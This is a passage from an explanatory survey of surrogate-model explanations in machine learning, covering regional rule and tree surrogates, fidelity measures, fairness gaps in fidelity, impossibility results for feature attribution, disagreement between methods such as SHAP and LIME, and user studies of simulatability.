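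Such questions also don't spare the reader the individual conditions. The single question in the 21-feature vote still lists 21 of them.

### Selecting features first

Another remedy is to select a few features before building the surrogate. An analyst might rank the features by their average absolute Shapley values, keep the top 20, and fit a tree or rule set to the primary model's outputs using only those features. The primary model still receives all its inputs. Going from 1,000 features to 20 reduces the number of possible rules with up to three conditions from 1.3 billion to 9,920.

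Selecting features also limits the surrogate's fidelity. If fidelity is based on squared error, the best possible surrogate predicts the primary model's average output given the selected features. For the small model, with all inputs equally likely, a surrogate of any size that uses only a can reproduce at most 59% of the variance. If the primary model uses only three of its 10,000 inputs, selecting those three doesn't reduce the fidelity a surrogate can reach. In the 21-feature vote, all the features are equally important, so a ranking can't identify any to drop, and keeping only 11 limits agreement to 77%.

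If a surrogate fits badly after feature selection, it may be too small, or the selected features may be insufficient. An analyst can check which by training a large, unreadable model on the same features to imitate the primary model. If the large model also fits badly, adding leaves or rules to the surrogate probably won't help.

The ranking method also affects which features are kept. Ranking each feature by its own correlation with the output would discard both features of exclusive-or, whereas ranking by average absolute Shapley value would keep them. Correlation also can't distinguish a feature that the primary model uses from an exact copy that it ignores. Dash and colleagues reduce the risk of losing an important feature by randomly selecting a new set of features each time they search for a rule, so a feature left out of one search can be included in the next.

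### Arranging rules in a hierarchy

A better display can make a large rule set easier to navigate. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, fit a tree-based surrogate, turn its paths into rules and arrange the rules in a hierarchy, with all conditions on the same feature lined up. This makes it easier than in a long list of text to spot two rules that differ in one condition but give different predictions. Users can set how faithful each rule must be, how much of the data the rules should cover, how long a rule may be and how finely the rules divide each feature.

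In a usability study, 24 volunteers answered questions about the rules with very high accuracy. Seven domain experts also used the system to explore a model. But arranging the rules doesn't reduce their number. If a user shrinks the display by asking for less coverage, the surrogate no longer describes what the primary model does with the inputs left uncovered.

A hierarchy of concepts can reduce the number of rules. An ordinary rule set has two layers: "and" joins the conditions within each rule, and "or" joins the rules. Extra layers let rules refer to intermediate concepts built from simpler conditions. *Bounds on the Size of Small Depth Circuits for Approximating Majority* (Amano, 2009) proves that with d layers, the smallest formula that approximates a majority vote over n features has size about 2 to the power of c · n^(1/(2d − 2)), where c is a constant that may depend on d and the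 error rate. For 10,000 features, n^(1/(2d − 2)) is 100 with two layers, 10 with three and about 4.6 with four.

But these smaller formulas may not be easier to read. Amano builds the intermediate concepts from randomly chosen features, so they wouldn't correspond to anything a reader knows. In the reading studies, one new concept took people as much time as about one and a half to six extra lines. Replacing thousands of rules with a few dozen concepts would therefore probably be worthwhile, but replacing three or four rules with one concept might not be.

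### Using higher-level features

Features that already mean something to the reader can reduce the number of inputs and leaves and give each question a meaning. If "number of yes answers" is a feature, the tree for the 21-feature vote has one easily understood question and two leaves. A tree for handwritten digits could test for a closed loop at the top or a straight stroke down the middle.

But someone has to choose these features and find a way to compute them. Counting yes answers is easy, but detecting a loop in a badly written 8 is difficult and may in practice take another neural network. If that network misses a loop, the tree may give a different answer from the primary model. If it finds loops reliably, the tree can be short and faithful, but the reader still doesn't know how the network detects loops from pixels, which may be the hardest part of recognising the digit.

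## Can a model be explained region by region?

A surrogate can also stay simple by covering only some of the inputs. Several methods explain the whole model by dividing the inputs into regions and fitting a simple surrogate in each. BETA fits rules in each of its neighbourhoods, while the methods below mostly fit linear or additive models.

### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

*Understanding surrogate explanations* describes a trade-off between a surrogate's complexity, fidelity and coverage. In one example, a decision tree with seven leaves and a depth of five agreed with the primary model on 92% of a grid of points. The paper argues that a smaller tree could reach the same 92% on a smaller region, but this depends on the region. The tree's errors probably lie near the boundary between the two classes, so the model could be harder to imitate in a small region around a winding stretch of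 that boundary than across the whole input space.

The paper also fitted logistic regressions to a neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. Each surrogate was trained on 2,000 points inside a circle of a different size around the same input. As the circle shrank, fidelity rose and then levelled off. One feature's coefficient was positive for the largest circle and negative for the smaller ones, so the surrogate for the largest circle got the direction of the feature's effect near the input wrong.

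In the small model, the single rule 8.5 + 7a + 5b covers every input but leaves 11% of the variance unexplained, the part outside the additive share. The rule 14 + 8b is exact for inputs with a = 1, but covering the remaining inputs exactly takes a second rule.

### Two rules for the small model

Splitting f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab on a gives:

- if a = 0, then f = 10 + 2b
- if a = 1, then f = 14 + 8b

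The feature b adds 2 without a and 8 with it, and the difference of 6 is the interaction. Shapley values hide this. With 0 as the baseline, they are the same for all three models below, but the regional rules tell the models apart:

| Model | Rule when a = 0 | Rule when a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab | 10 + 2b | 14 + 8b |
| 10 + 7a + 5b | 10 + 5b | 17 + 5b |
| 10 + a − b + 12ab | 10 − b | 11 + 11b |

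The effect of a is harder to find because a is constant within each region. Subtracting one rule from the other shows that switching a on adds 4 + 6b.

### Trees with a model in each leaf

A *model-based tree* is a decision tree whose leaves contain small models instead of fixed predictions. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four ways of growing these trees, with a linear model in each leaf.

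SLIM tries every possible split, fits a model on each side, and keeps the split with the smallest total squared error. In the small model, splitting on either a or b removes all the error, and splitting on c removes none.

The other three methods first use a statistical test to choose a feature, then look for the best threshold on that feature alone. MOB and CTree test whether the coefficients should differ between parts of the data. The best single linear rule for the small model gives b a coefficient of 5. When b is 1, the rule's output is too high if a is 0 (13.5 instead of 12) and too low if a is 1 (20.5 instead of 22). The coefficient of b should therefore depend on a, so a is a good feature to split on. GUIDE uses only the sign of each error, and it tests pairs of features as well as single ones. The pairs are necessary here because positive and negative errors are equally common whichever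 value a takes.

Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data. In one design, the primary model was close to x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃, with each feature spread evenly between −1 and 1. The slope of x₂ is 4 + 3x₃, which changes smoothly, so no finite number of linear rules is exact. Dividing the range of x₃ into k equal parts leaves a fraction 0.15/k² of the variance unexplained:

| Regions | Variance reproduced |
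|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 2 | 96.3% |
| 4 | 99.1% |
| 16 | 99.9% |

The experimental results match this calculation. When the primary model was a linear model that included the interaction, SLIM reproduced 96.3% of the variance with about two regions and 99.9% with about 16. The researchers conclude that smooth interactions need too many regions for these trees to be easy to read. But four equal regions would reach 99%, so the conclusion depends on how much fidelity the reader needs.

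In another design, the slope of x₂ depended on a yes-or-no feature and on whether x₁ was above its average, so four regions were enough. SLIM and GUIDE found four, while MOB and CTree mostly split on x₂ itself and produced many more. *Interpretation of black box models using tree-based surrogate models* (Loibl, 2023) reports results for trees fitted directly to the simulated outcomes. SLIM and GUIDE explained 98.8% of the variance in new outcomes with four leaves. MOB explained at most 96.5% with 13 to 15 leaves, and CTree about 94% with 12 to 14.

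Loibl also applied the methods to a primary model that predicts the value of annuity contracts from eight features. Here each leaf contained a sum of curves instead of a linear model. The results for SLIM on new data were:

| Regions | Variance reproduced | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 16.4 |
| 8 | 99.7% | 4.3 |
| 105 | 99.99% | 1.1 |

The largest error matters because insurance rules limit it to protect individual customers. Eight regions are a good compromise for someone who wants to understand the model. The tree's first splits were all on the increment factor, and the other features had stronger effects in regions where this factor was higher. With 105 regions and eight features, a reader would have up to 840 effects to compare, and Loibl considers a tree of that size hardly possible to interpret.

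### Sampling the whole input space

*GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) builds a similar tree using only the range of each feature from the training data. It spreads sample points evenly across these ranges, runs the primary model on each point, and fits a linear model to the outputs.

To choose a split, GLEAMS sorts the points by one feature at a time. It keeps a running total of the linear model's errors, each multiplied by the point's feature values, which indicates whether each coefficient is too high or too low for the points so far. It splits where this total is furthest from zero. If we sort the inputs of the small model by a, the points where b's coefficient is too high all come before the points where it is too low, so the total is furthest from zero at the boundary between a = 0 and a = 1. GLEAMS stops splitting a region when the linear model accounts for 95% of the variance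 there or too few points remain.

Each region's coefficients then explain the predictions in it, without further runs of the primary model. The user can also see from the region's boundaries where those coefficients apply, which is not possible with LIME. To answer a what-if question, the user changes the value of one feature and follows the surrogate's output from region to region.

GLEAMS ranks features globally by averaging their absolute coefficients across regions, weighted by each region's volume. This can miss a feature completely. Suppose a model outputs 0 for incomes below 30,000 and 1 for incomes above it. Income alone determines the output, but its whole effect is in the jump between the two regions. Its coefficient is zero within each region, so its importance is also zero.

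On two artificial models made of linear pieces, the surrogates' average R² within their regions was 1 for one model and 0.98 for the other. On real data, Visani and colleagues instead tested whether the features with the largest coefficients also changed the output most within a region. The table gives the rank correlation for neural networks.

| Data set | GLEAMS | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
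| Wine | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| House prices | −0.19 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

Visani and colleagues attribute the poor results on the last two data sets to their larger number of features, and expect more sample points to help. But the number of points needed could grow very quickly with the number of features, since dividing each of 20 features in half gives more than a million regions.

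### Grouping inputs with similar explanations

*Equi-explanation Maps* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) looks for regions where local explanations agree. The method applies to models that choose between two classes, and it begins with a box containing all the inputs of interest. For each corner of the box, it finds the nearest point where the predicted class changes and fits a linear model around that point. If the explanations at the corners differ too much, it halves the box along the feature whose two ends have the most different explanations, then repeats these steps on each half. Finally, it merges boxes with similar explanations.

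The user gets a table of each feature's weight in each region. In one table for a heart-disease model, cholesterol had a weight of 0.68 for people aged 29 to 44 with cholesterol between 285 and 364. In a region for people aged 63 to 77 with lower cholesterol, its weight was 0.20, and age had the largest weight, 0.45.

With four regions, the maps matched the primary models on 86% of inputs for heart disease and 88% for diabetes, averaged over four kinds of model. Four LIME explanations chosen by submodular pick, each applied to the inputs nearest to it, matched them on 49% and 56%. However, the maps contained about five times as many numbers, because they also include the limits of every box.

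A box with d features has 2^d corners, so the first step needs 256 local explanations for eight features and over a million for 20. Agreement at the corners doesn't guarantee agreement in the middle. In a test, ten students were better at identifying the main features in part of the input space with the maps than with two-level rules from MUSE, but slightly worse at predicting the model's output. The first result is weak evidence for the maps, because Chowdhury and colleagues took the correct answers from LIME, which their local explanations approximate.

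### Dividing by the primary model's output

In *Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations*, Ahuja, Zame and van der Schaar (2018) sort the data by the primary model's output and divide the sorted data into ranges. They can also divide each range into clusters of similar inputs. An exact search finds the cut points that give the smallest total error when each region has its own linear model.

One test of region-by-region explanation used a random forest that predicts house prices in Boston. It divided the predicted prices into four regions: below $19,000, $19,000 to $26,000, $26,000 to $35,000, and above $35,000. This gave a mean squared error of 3.4, compared with 16.8 for a single linear model and 21.2 for a four-leaf tree with a fixed prediction in each leaf. The local crime rate was among the five most important features only in the most expensive region.

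The comparison favours the regional surrogate because it uses the forest's own prediction to decide which linear model applies. Knowing that a price is between 19 and 26 rules out most large errors. Using this surrogate on a new house therefore requires running the forest first.

### Splitting to reduce interactions

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) choose splits that directly reduce interactions. They vary one feature and record how the output changes, which gives one curve per case. They then measure how far these curves are from their average, the partial dependence curve. If a feature has no interactions, all its curves have the same shape. In the small model, switching feature b on adds 2 in half of the cases and 8 in the other half, so the average is 5. After a split on feature a, every case matches the average for its region.

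GRANITE tries many splits and keeps the one that reduces this disagreement most, summed over the features. Earlier methods called REPID, GADGET and FD-Trees are special cases of the same framework. On hourly bicycle rentals, with boosted trees as the primary model, the disagreement fell as follows:

| Maximum number of regions | Disagreement left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 8 | 4% |

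These figures show how much of the original disagreement remains, so they are not directly comparable with the R² values above. If a model is already close to a plain sum, all of the original disagreement may be only a small part of its output. The regions were useful here because they separated two patterns that a single curve for all days would have blurred together. The curve for the hour peaked during the morning and evening commutes on working days, and in the afternoon on other days.

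GRANITE can also choose splits that bring marginal and conditional explanations closer together. If c always equals a in the small model, splitting on a makes both features constant within each region, so the two kinds of explanation no longer differ. On the bicycle data, splitting into eight regions reduced the gap between the marginal and conditional curves to 11% of its original size.

### When many features interact

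Suppose a model adds up ten products of yes-or-no features, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₁₀b₁₀. A linear rule is exact in a region only if the region fixes at least one feature from every pair. Every path in the tree must therefore include at least ten splits, so the tree needs at least 1,024 leaves to reproduce a formula with ten terms.

The number is large because every feature has to share the same regions. The effect of b₁ depends only on a₁, so two curves for b₁ would be enough. If each feature can have its own regions, the explanation needs ten more curves than an additive model.

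*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses this idea in a method called CALM. CALM uses a complex model only to find the regions and then fits its curves to the true outcomes, so it is not strictly a surrogate. Across 24 data sets, it added an average of about eight curves to an additive model. Where boosted trees were more accurate than the additive model, CALM typically closed about a third of the gap.

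Separate regions make the effect of changing a feature harder to read. In CALM's model of bicycle rentals, temperature and year each have one curve for hours up to 6 and another for hours from 7 onwards. Changing the hour from 6 to 7 therefore changes the hour's own contribution and also switches the curves for temperature and year, which adds between 36 and 334 rentals. The plots mark such jumps with a dotted line and an arrow. In a test with 25 people, participants answered only 54% of questions about the hour's effect correctly with these plots, though this was better than the 34% with heatmaps of the interactions.

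For a smooth interaction, it may be simpler to show how an effect changes than to divide the inputs into regions. In the simulated model with the term 3x₂x₃, one line showing that the slope of x₂ is 4 + 3x₃ replaces all 16 regions. *SAILS* (2026) fits additive surrogates to local effects like this slope and chooses a plot to suit the form of each interaction. It works well for pairs of features but less well for strongly correlated features and for interactions among larger groups.

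### Do the regions stay the same?

In the small model, splitting on b instead of a gives the rules 10 + 4a and 12 + 10a. Both splits are exact, so a tiny change in the data could determine which one an analyst sees. Two explanations can therefore use different regions and still agree about the model.

The number of regions can also change from one sample to the next. In the simulations with the smooth interaction, Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues repeated the whole process 100 times on new data from the same formula. The linear primary model was almost identical each time, but SLIM's trees had from 5 to 16 leaves with one of the three stopping settings, while MOB's had 14 to 16 at every setting. The researchers recommend MOB and CTree for smooth interactions because their trees were more stable, and SLIM and GUIDE when effects differ between distinct groups.

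CALM's regions were more consistent. When the researchers refitted it on five overlapping parts of each data set, 71% of the features had the same structure in all five fits. That figure includes features that CALM never split, so it probably overstates the agreement for features with several regions. When the same split recurred in at least three fits, its threshold moved by a median of only 0.08 standard deviations of the feature. Refitting a surrogate this way is a practical check on which boundaries to trust.

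## What does high fidelity guarantee?

Researchers judged most of the surrogates described so far by their fidelity. A high score means that a surrogate's outputs match the primary model's on the inputs tested, but it doesn't guarantee that the surrogate uses the same features, predicts real outcomes well or works equally well for everyone.

### What the usual measures compare

Label agreement is the share of cases that the surrogate and the primary model put in the same class. For numerical outputs, R² is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's average squared error to the variance of the primary model's outputs. Researchers usually calculate these scores for a global surrogate on real cases held out from fitting, so the scores don't measure how closely it matches the primary model on unusual inputs.

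Testing the fidelity of a single-prediction explanation requires inputs other than the one explained. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) scores LIME by its R² on the weighted samples around the explained input. It scores KernelSHAP by the *reconstruction error*, the gap between the prediction and the sum of the average output and all the attributions. This error tests KernelSHAP only at the explained input, where its regression already forces that sum to equal the prediction.

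The same surrogate can therefore get very different scores on different fidelity measures. For example, the Shapley surrogate for the small model f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab is 10 + 7a + 5b. Its reconstruction error at a = b = 1 is zero. Its R² over all eight inputs is only 0.78, because it is 3 too high whenever exactly one of a and b is 1. Its label agreement is 100% if outputs of 20 or more count as "high" and the rest as "low".

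A *deletion test* removes features from the explained input in order of their attributions and records how fast the output falls. In the small model, removing a, b and then c lowers the output from 22 to 12, then to 10, where it stays. Only the order matters, so attributions of 100, 1 and 0 would give the same result as 7, 5 and 0. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) distinguishes tests for important features that an explanation left out from tests for unimportant ones that it included. An explanation that includes only a looks good when we remove a. Removing b and c instead lowers the output from 22 to 14, which shows that the explanation left out b.

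Deletion tests also run the model on unrealistic inputs. ROAR (remove and retrain) avoids this by removing the top-ranked features from all the data and training a new model. Sarpong and Commey consider it one of the more defensible tests, though computationally demanding. But it can make an important feature look unimportant. If c always equals a, the new model can use c instead, so removing a doesn't hurt its performance.

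### A close match that uses the wrong feature

The surrogate 10 + 4c + 2b + 6bc from the first section matches the small model perfectly when c always equals a, although the model ignores c. The surrogate can mislead even when the match is imperfect. Suppose a and b are independent fair coin flips, and c equals a in 98% of cases, regardless of b. The table compares the R² of this surrogate with that of the best sum of separate terms for a and b.

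| Surrogate | c equals a in 98% of cases | c unrelated to a |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 4c + 2b + 6bc | 0.94 | −0.40 |
| 8.5 + 7a + 5b | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Someone choosing a surrogate by fidelity would pick the one that uses the wrong feature. If the link between a and c breaks, that surrogate does worse than always predicting the average.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) discusses a linear model that the news organisation ProPublica fitted to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts reoffending. ProPublica concluded from this model that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If the score varies non-linearly with age, a linear term for age leaves errors that a term for race can partly absorb. The linear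 model could then be a fair summary of how the scores vary with race and still be wrong about how COMPAS calculates them.

Fidelity also falls in practice when correlations between features change. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) fitted explanations to neural networks on artificial data and then altered those correlations. MUSE's two-level rules lost the most fidelity, followed closely by LIME and SHAP. ROPE, the paper's own method, is designed to withstand such shifts and lost less than 10%. However, the networks had learned randomly chosen labels, so they may have been more irregular than networks trained on real patterns.

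### A close match that predicts badly

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) lists accuracy and fidelity as separate requirements, and Craven and Shavlik's trees already showed that the two can differ. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, shows how much they can differ. He trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted one linear model to the network's outputs as a surrogate and, for comparison, another directly to the true costs.

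| Model | R² against the network | R² against true costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1 | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to true costs | not reported | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The surrogate misses only 8% of the variance in the network's outputs, but that 8% can include most of what makes the network better than a linear model.

It is unsurprising that the surrogate did no better than the direct fit, because no linear model can have a smaller squared error on the cases used for fitting than the one fitted to the true costs. The 0.11 difference in R² is harder to explain. If both were least-squares fits to the same cases, a linear correction could remove 0.11 of the network's total error of 0.13. That would raise the network's R² to about 0.98, which seems too high for insurance costs. Differences in how the models were trained or tested probably account for some of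 the gap.

In another experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network and its surrogate on California house prices from areas in the middle 80% of incomes. Fidelity was about 0.65 both there and in the richest 10% of areas. In the middle group, the surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was much larger than the network's (0.72 compared with 0.52). In the richest areas, despite the similar fidelity, it was smaller (0.84 compared with 0.93), because the network did badly on incomes outside its training data.

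Many researchers read explanations of a model as findings about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data rather than the model. In simulations where the true relationship was linear, the explanations often got even the direction of an effect wrong.

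In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average. If each year of age adds $250 to a person's costs, someone ten years younger than average has a SHAP value of −$2,500 for age, and a reader might conclude that age lowers costs. Dividing the SHAP value by the difference from the average recovers the coefficient of $250 per year. Ragodos and colleagues found that this helped, as did averaging explanations over several accurate models, but that combining SHAP with LIME did not. They recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by other means.

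### Fidelity for different groups

A surrogate's average fidelity can also hide poor fidelity for a small group. If the surrogate agrees with the primary model for 60% of people in a group that makes up 5% of the population, and for 97% of everyone else, its overall agreement is still about 95%.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this on four data sets. The table shows, in percentage points, how far label agreement for the worst-served group fell below the average when the primary model was a neural network. The additive model (GAM) and the tree are global surrogates.

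| Prediction | Groups compared | LIME | GAM | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 2, by sex | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | 5, by race | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | 2, by sex | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | 2, by race | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The 13.5-point gap for global surrogates is an extreme, and most of the gaps were small. The bar exam data had five groups, so the worst-served group could more easily be far from the average. The worst-served group isn't always a minority. For LIME on the income data, agreement for the two sexes differed by 20.6 points, but the worse-served sex was only 6.9 points below the average, so it must make up about two-thirds of the people.

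SHAP had no fidelity gaps between groups when it used all the features, because its attributions always add up to the prediction. Gaps appeared when the explanations used fewer features, as they often do in practice. Fitting trees to equal numbers of examples from each group didn't reliably help, and in one case it made the gap much larger. For LIME, fitting the surrogate once and then refitting it with more weight on its mistakes reduced the gaps on three of the four data sets.

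These gaps matter to anyone using a surrogate to check a model for discrimination. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of men and 60% of women. A surrogate makes the same decisions, except that it switches 5% of all men from rejected to approved and 5% of all women from approved to rejected. It therefore approves 65% of men and 55% of women, a gap of 10 points where the model has none. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that this distortion always equals the difference between the groups' average signed errors, here +5 and −5 points. Label agreement would not reveal the problem, because it is 95% for both groups.

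### When attributions are no better than guessing

Someone who sees a large positive attribution for income may conclude that a higher income would have raised the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and similar methods can't support such conclusions in general. The proof concerns how the output responds to a small change in one feature from its current value while the others stay fixed.

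Their theorem applies to any method with two properties. *Completeness* is local accuracy with the average output over the baseline as the starting point. *Linearity* means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Both SHAP and integrated gradients have these properties.

The result also assumes that the baseline includes at least one training case where the feature's value is outside the short range in question. The second assumption is that the class of possible models includes ones that combine any of the behaviours being compared inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption.

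Two lending models show why the theorem holds. Both use only income, in thousands of dollars. The applicant's income is 50, and the baseline income is 80. Each model follows straight lines between the points in the table.

| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 55 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 55 | 55 | 45 |
| 80 | 30 | 30 |

Completeness gives income an attribution of 50 − 30 = 20 in both models. But near an income of 50, earning more raises the score in model A and lowers it in model B, so the attribution can't be used to tell the models apart. Changing the score at an income of 80 could produce any other attribution without affecting the score near 50. Adding features that the models ignore doesn't help distinguish them, because linearity still gives income an attribution of 20.

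The formal result concerns tests that use only the attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling. In the worst case, such a test's rates of correct answers for the two kinds add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

This result concerns guarantees over a whole class of models, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead people about real ones. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. They tested whether attributions could show which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and methods based on the model's slope sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

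Knowing something about the model can make the same attribution useful. If the lender guarantees that the score either always rises or always falls with income, the 20 shows that it falls, since the score is lower at 80 than at 50. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider range of explanations. They are uninformative under weak or no assumptions about the model, but informative if we assume that it is simple or robust. The paper conjectures that only simple models have useful local explanations at every input.

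### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. For the lending models, a single run at an income of 51 is enough, because model A gives 51 and model B gives 49.

Checking a whole range takes more runs. Suppose we want to know whether the output ever moves by ε or more within a range of length δ, and we know that its slope never exceeds L. A bump of height ε is then at least 2ε/L wide, so a random point in the range lands on it with a probability of at least 2ε/(Lδ). After n random points, the chance of having found it is at least

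1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 runs have a 90% chance of finding the bump. There are no false alarms, because a constant output can't appear to change.

The number of runs needed to query a model directly grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs detect more than 90% of models whose output changes by more than 1% when the features change by 5%, provided that the slope is at most 1. This is practical for a fast model, but not when the input is a picture with thousands of pixels. Direct queries also give information only about the specific behaviour they test.

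### How much methods disagree

Different explanation methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they often ran into such disagreements. The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable.

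The researchers turned these concerns into six measures and used them to compare LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. *Rank agreement* also requires each shared feature to have the same position in both rankings. The other four measures account for the signs of the attributions or compare the order of a chosen set of features.

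For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of explanation methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 for patches, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of only 0.001 for individual pixels. The size of the features evidently affects agreement as much as the method does.

High feature agreement on the COMPAS data is weak evidence that two methods agree. The data have only seven features, and the researchers compared the top five, so two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average. They would put the same feature in a given position only 14% of the time.

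*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) also found more agreement on which features were important than on their order. It ranked the features of a credit-risk model by SHAP and by LIME, averaging over many predictions. The two rankings shared eight of their top ten features, but the feature LIME ranked first was eleventh under SHAP.

When Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or gave no way to choose. Choosing the explanation most methods agree on isn't safe either. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is faithful. For example, if c always equals a in the data, two surrogates fitted to that data could both credit c even if the model uses only a.

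*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the primary model so that its explanations agree. This may produce a simpler model that is easier to explain, but agreement is then no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that changing the type of model can also create disagreement, since models with matching predictions can still get different SHAP attributions.

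### Different approximations of the same model

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, argue that explanation methods disagree because they approximate the model on different inputs and measure the error differently. They show that eight common methods all fit a linear model to the original model near the explained input. For example, SmoothGrad adds random noise to the features and matches the original model's slope, while KernelSHAP switches features on and off and matches its output.

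The choice of explanation method can reverse a feature ranking even when the primary model is linear. Take f = 3x + y at x = 1 and y = 10, with zero as the baseline. The gradient and SmoothGrad give the slopes, 3 for x and 1 for y, so x ranks first. KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input give 3 for x and 10 for y, so y ranks first. Both rankings are correct, because the slopes measure the effect of adding one unit to a feature, while the other values measure the effect of removing the feature. Krishna and colleagues saw this split on the COMPAS data. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed.

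Han and colleagues also prove that no linear explanation of a non-linear model is accurate everywhere. In the small model, for example, adding the outputs for the two cases where a and b are equal and subtracting the other two gives 10 + 22 − 14 − 12 = 6. The same sum is always zero for a surrogate with separate terms for a and b, so its errors must total at least 6 over the four cases, and at least one must be 1.5 or more.

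One suggested minimum standard for choosing a method is that the explanation should recover the primary model's coefficients when that model is itself linear. For continuous features, this favours the gradient and SmoothGrad. The standard suits someone who wants to know the effect of a small change, but not someone who wants to divide a prediction's difference from a baseline among the features, which is what KernelSHAP is for.

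The choice of test has the same effect. On a network that predicted life expectancy, replacing features with zero favoured LIME, KernelSHAP and the other methods that compare with zero, while adding random noise favoured the gradient and SmoothGrad. Methods did best on the kind of change they were built around, which may also partly explain why slope-based methods did better in Bilodeau and colleagues' tests of small changes. Selbæk and Hammer's comparison of quality metrics could not settle which question an explanation should answer, because it tested only whether metrics detect damage to an explanation.

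### What to report with an explanation

Because an attribution depends on so many choices, Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things to report. They illustrate it with a credit-risk model explained using TreeSHAP.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and output explained | Boosted trees, probability of default |
| Features and how they are displayed | 14 columns of a table |
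| Baseline | 1,000 cases from the training data |
| Value function | Marginal |
| Path or sampling method | Exact TreeSHAP |
| Properties satisfied | Local accuracy, consistency, symmetry and others |
| Approximation error and random seeds | None, because the calculation is exact |
| Sanity check | Attributions change when the model's weights are randomised |
| Fidelity and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
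| Known weaknesses | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The example itself does not meet the ninth item, which requires a measure of stability as well as one of fidelity. The checklist also omits fidelity for separate groups and the decision the explanation is meant to inform. The report on the lending models could include all ten items and still leave the applicant believing that a higher income would help.

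Fidelity is more useful for sorting out disagreements between explanation methods. Sarpong and Commey advise against concluding that two methods conflict until one has checked that they explain the same output with the same features, then compared their baselines and value functions, and then measured the approximation error of each. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* does the last step simply, by running the same method on the same input with different random seeds and recording how much the attributions change. A difference counts as large only if it exceeds 95% of the differences that the seeds alone produce.

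## Do surrogate explanations help the people who use them?

An explanation can match the primary model closely and still be useless to its reader. Researchers have therefore tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do, find its faults and make better decisions. Most of the benefits they found were small or uncertain.

### Predicting what the model will do

*Simulatability* is how well a person can predict a model's outputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested 32 undergraduates to measure how much explanations improve it. In the first kind of test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for those new inputs again. The model was wrong on half of the new inputs, so students could not succeed by working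 out the true answers. In the second kind, students saw an input and the model's output for it, then predicted the output for an edited version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

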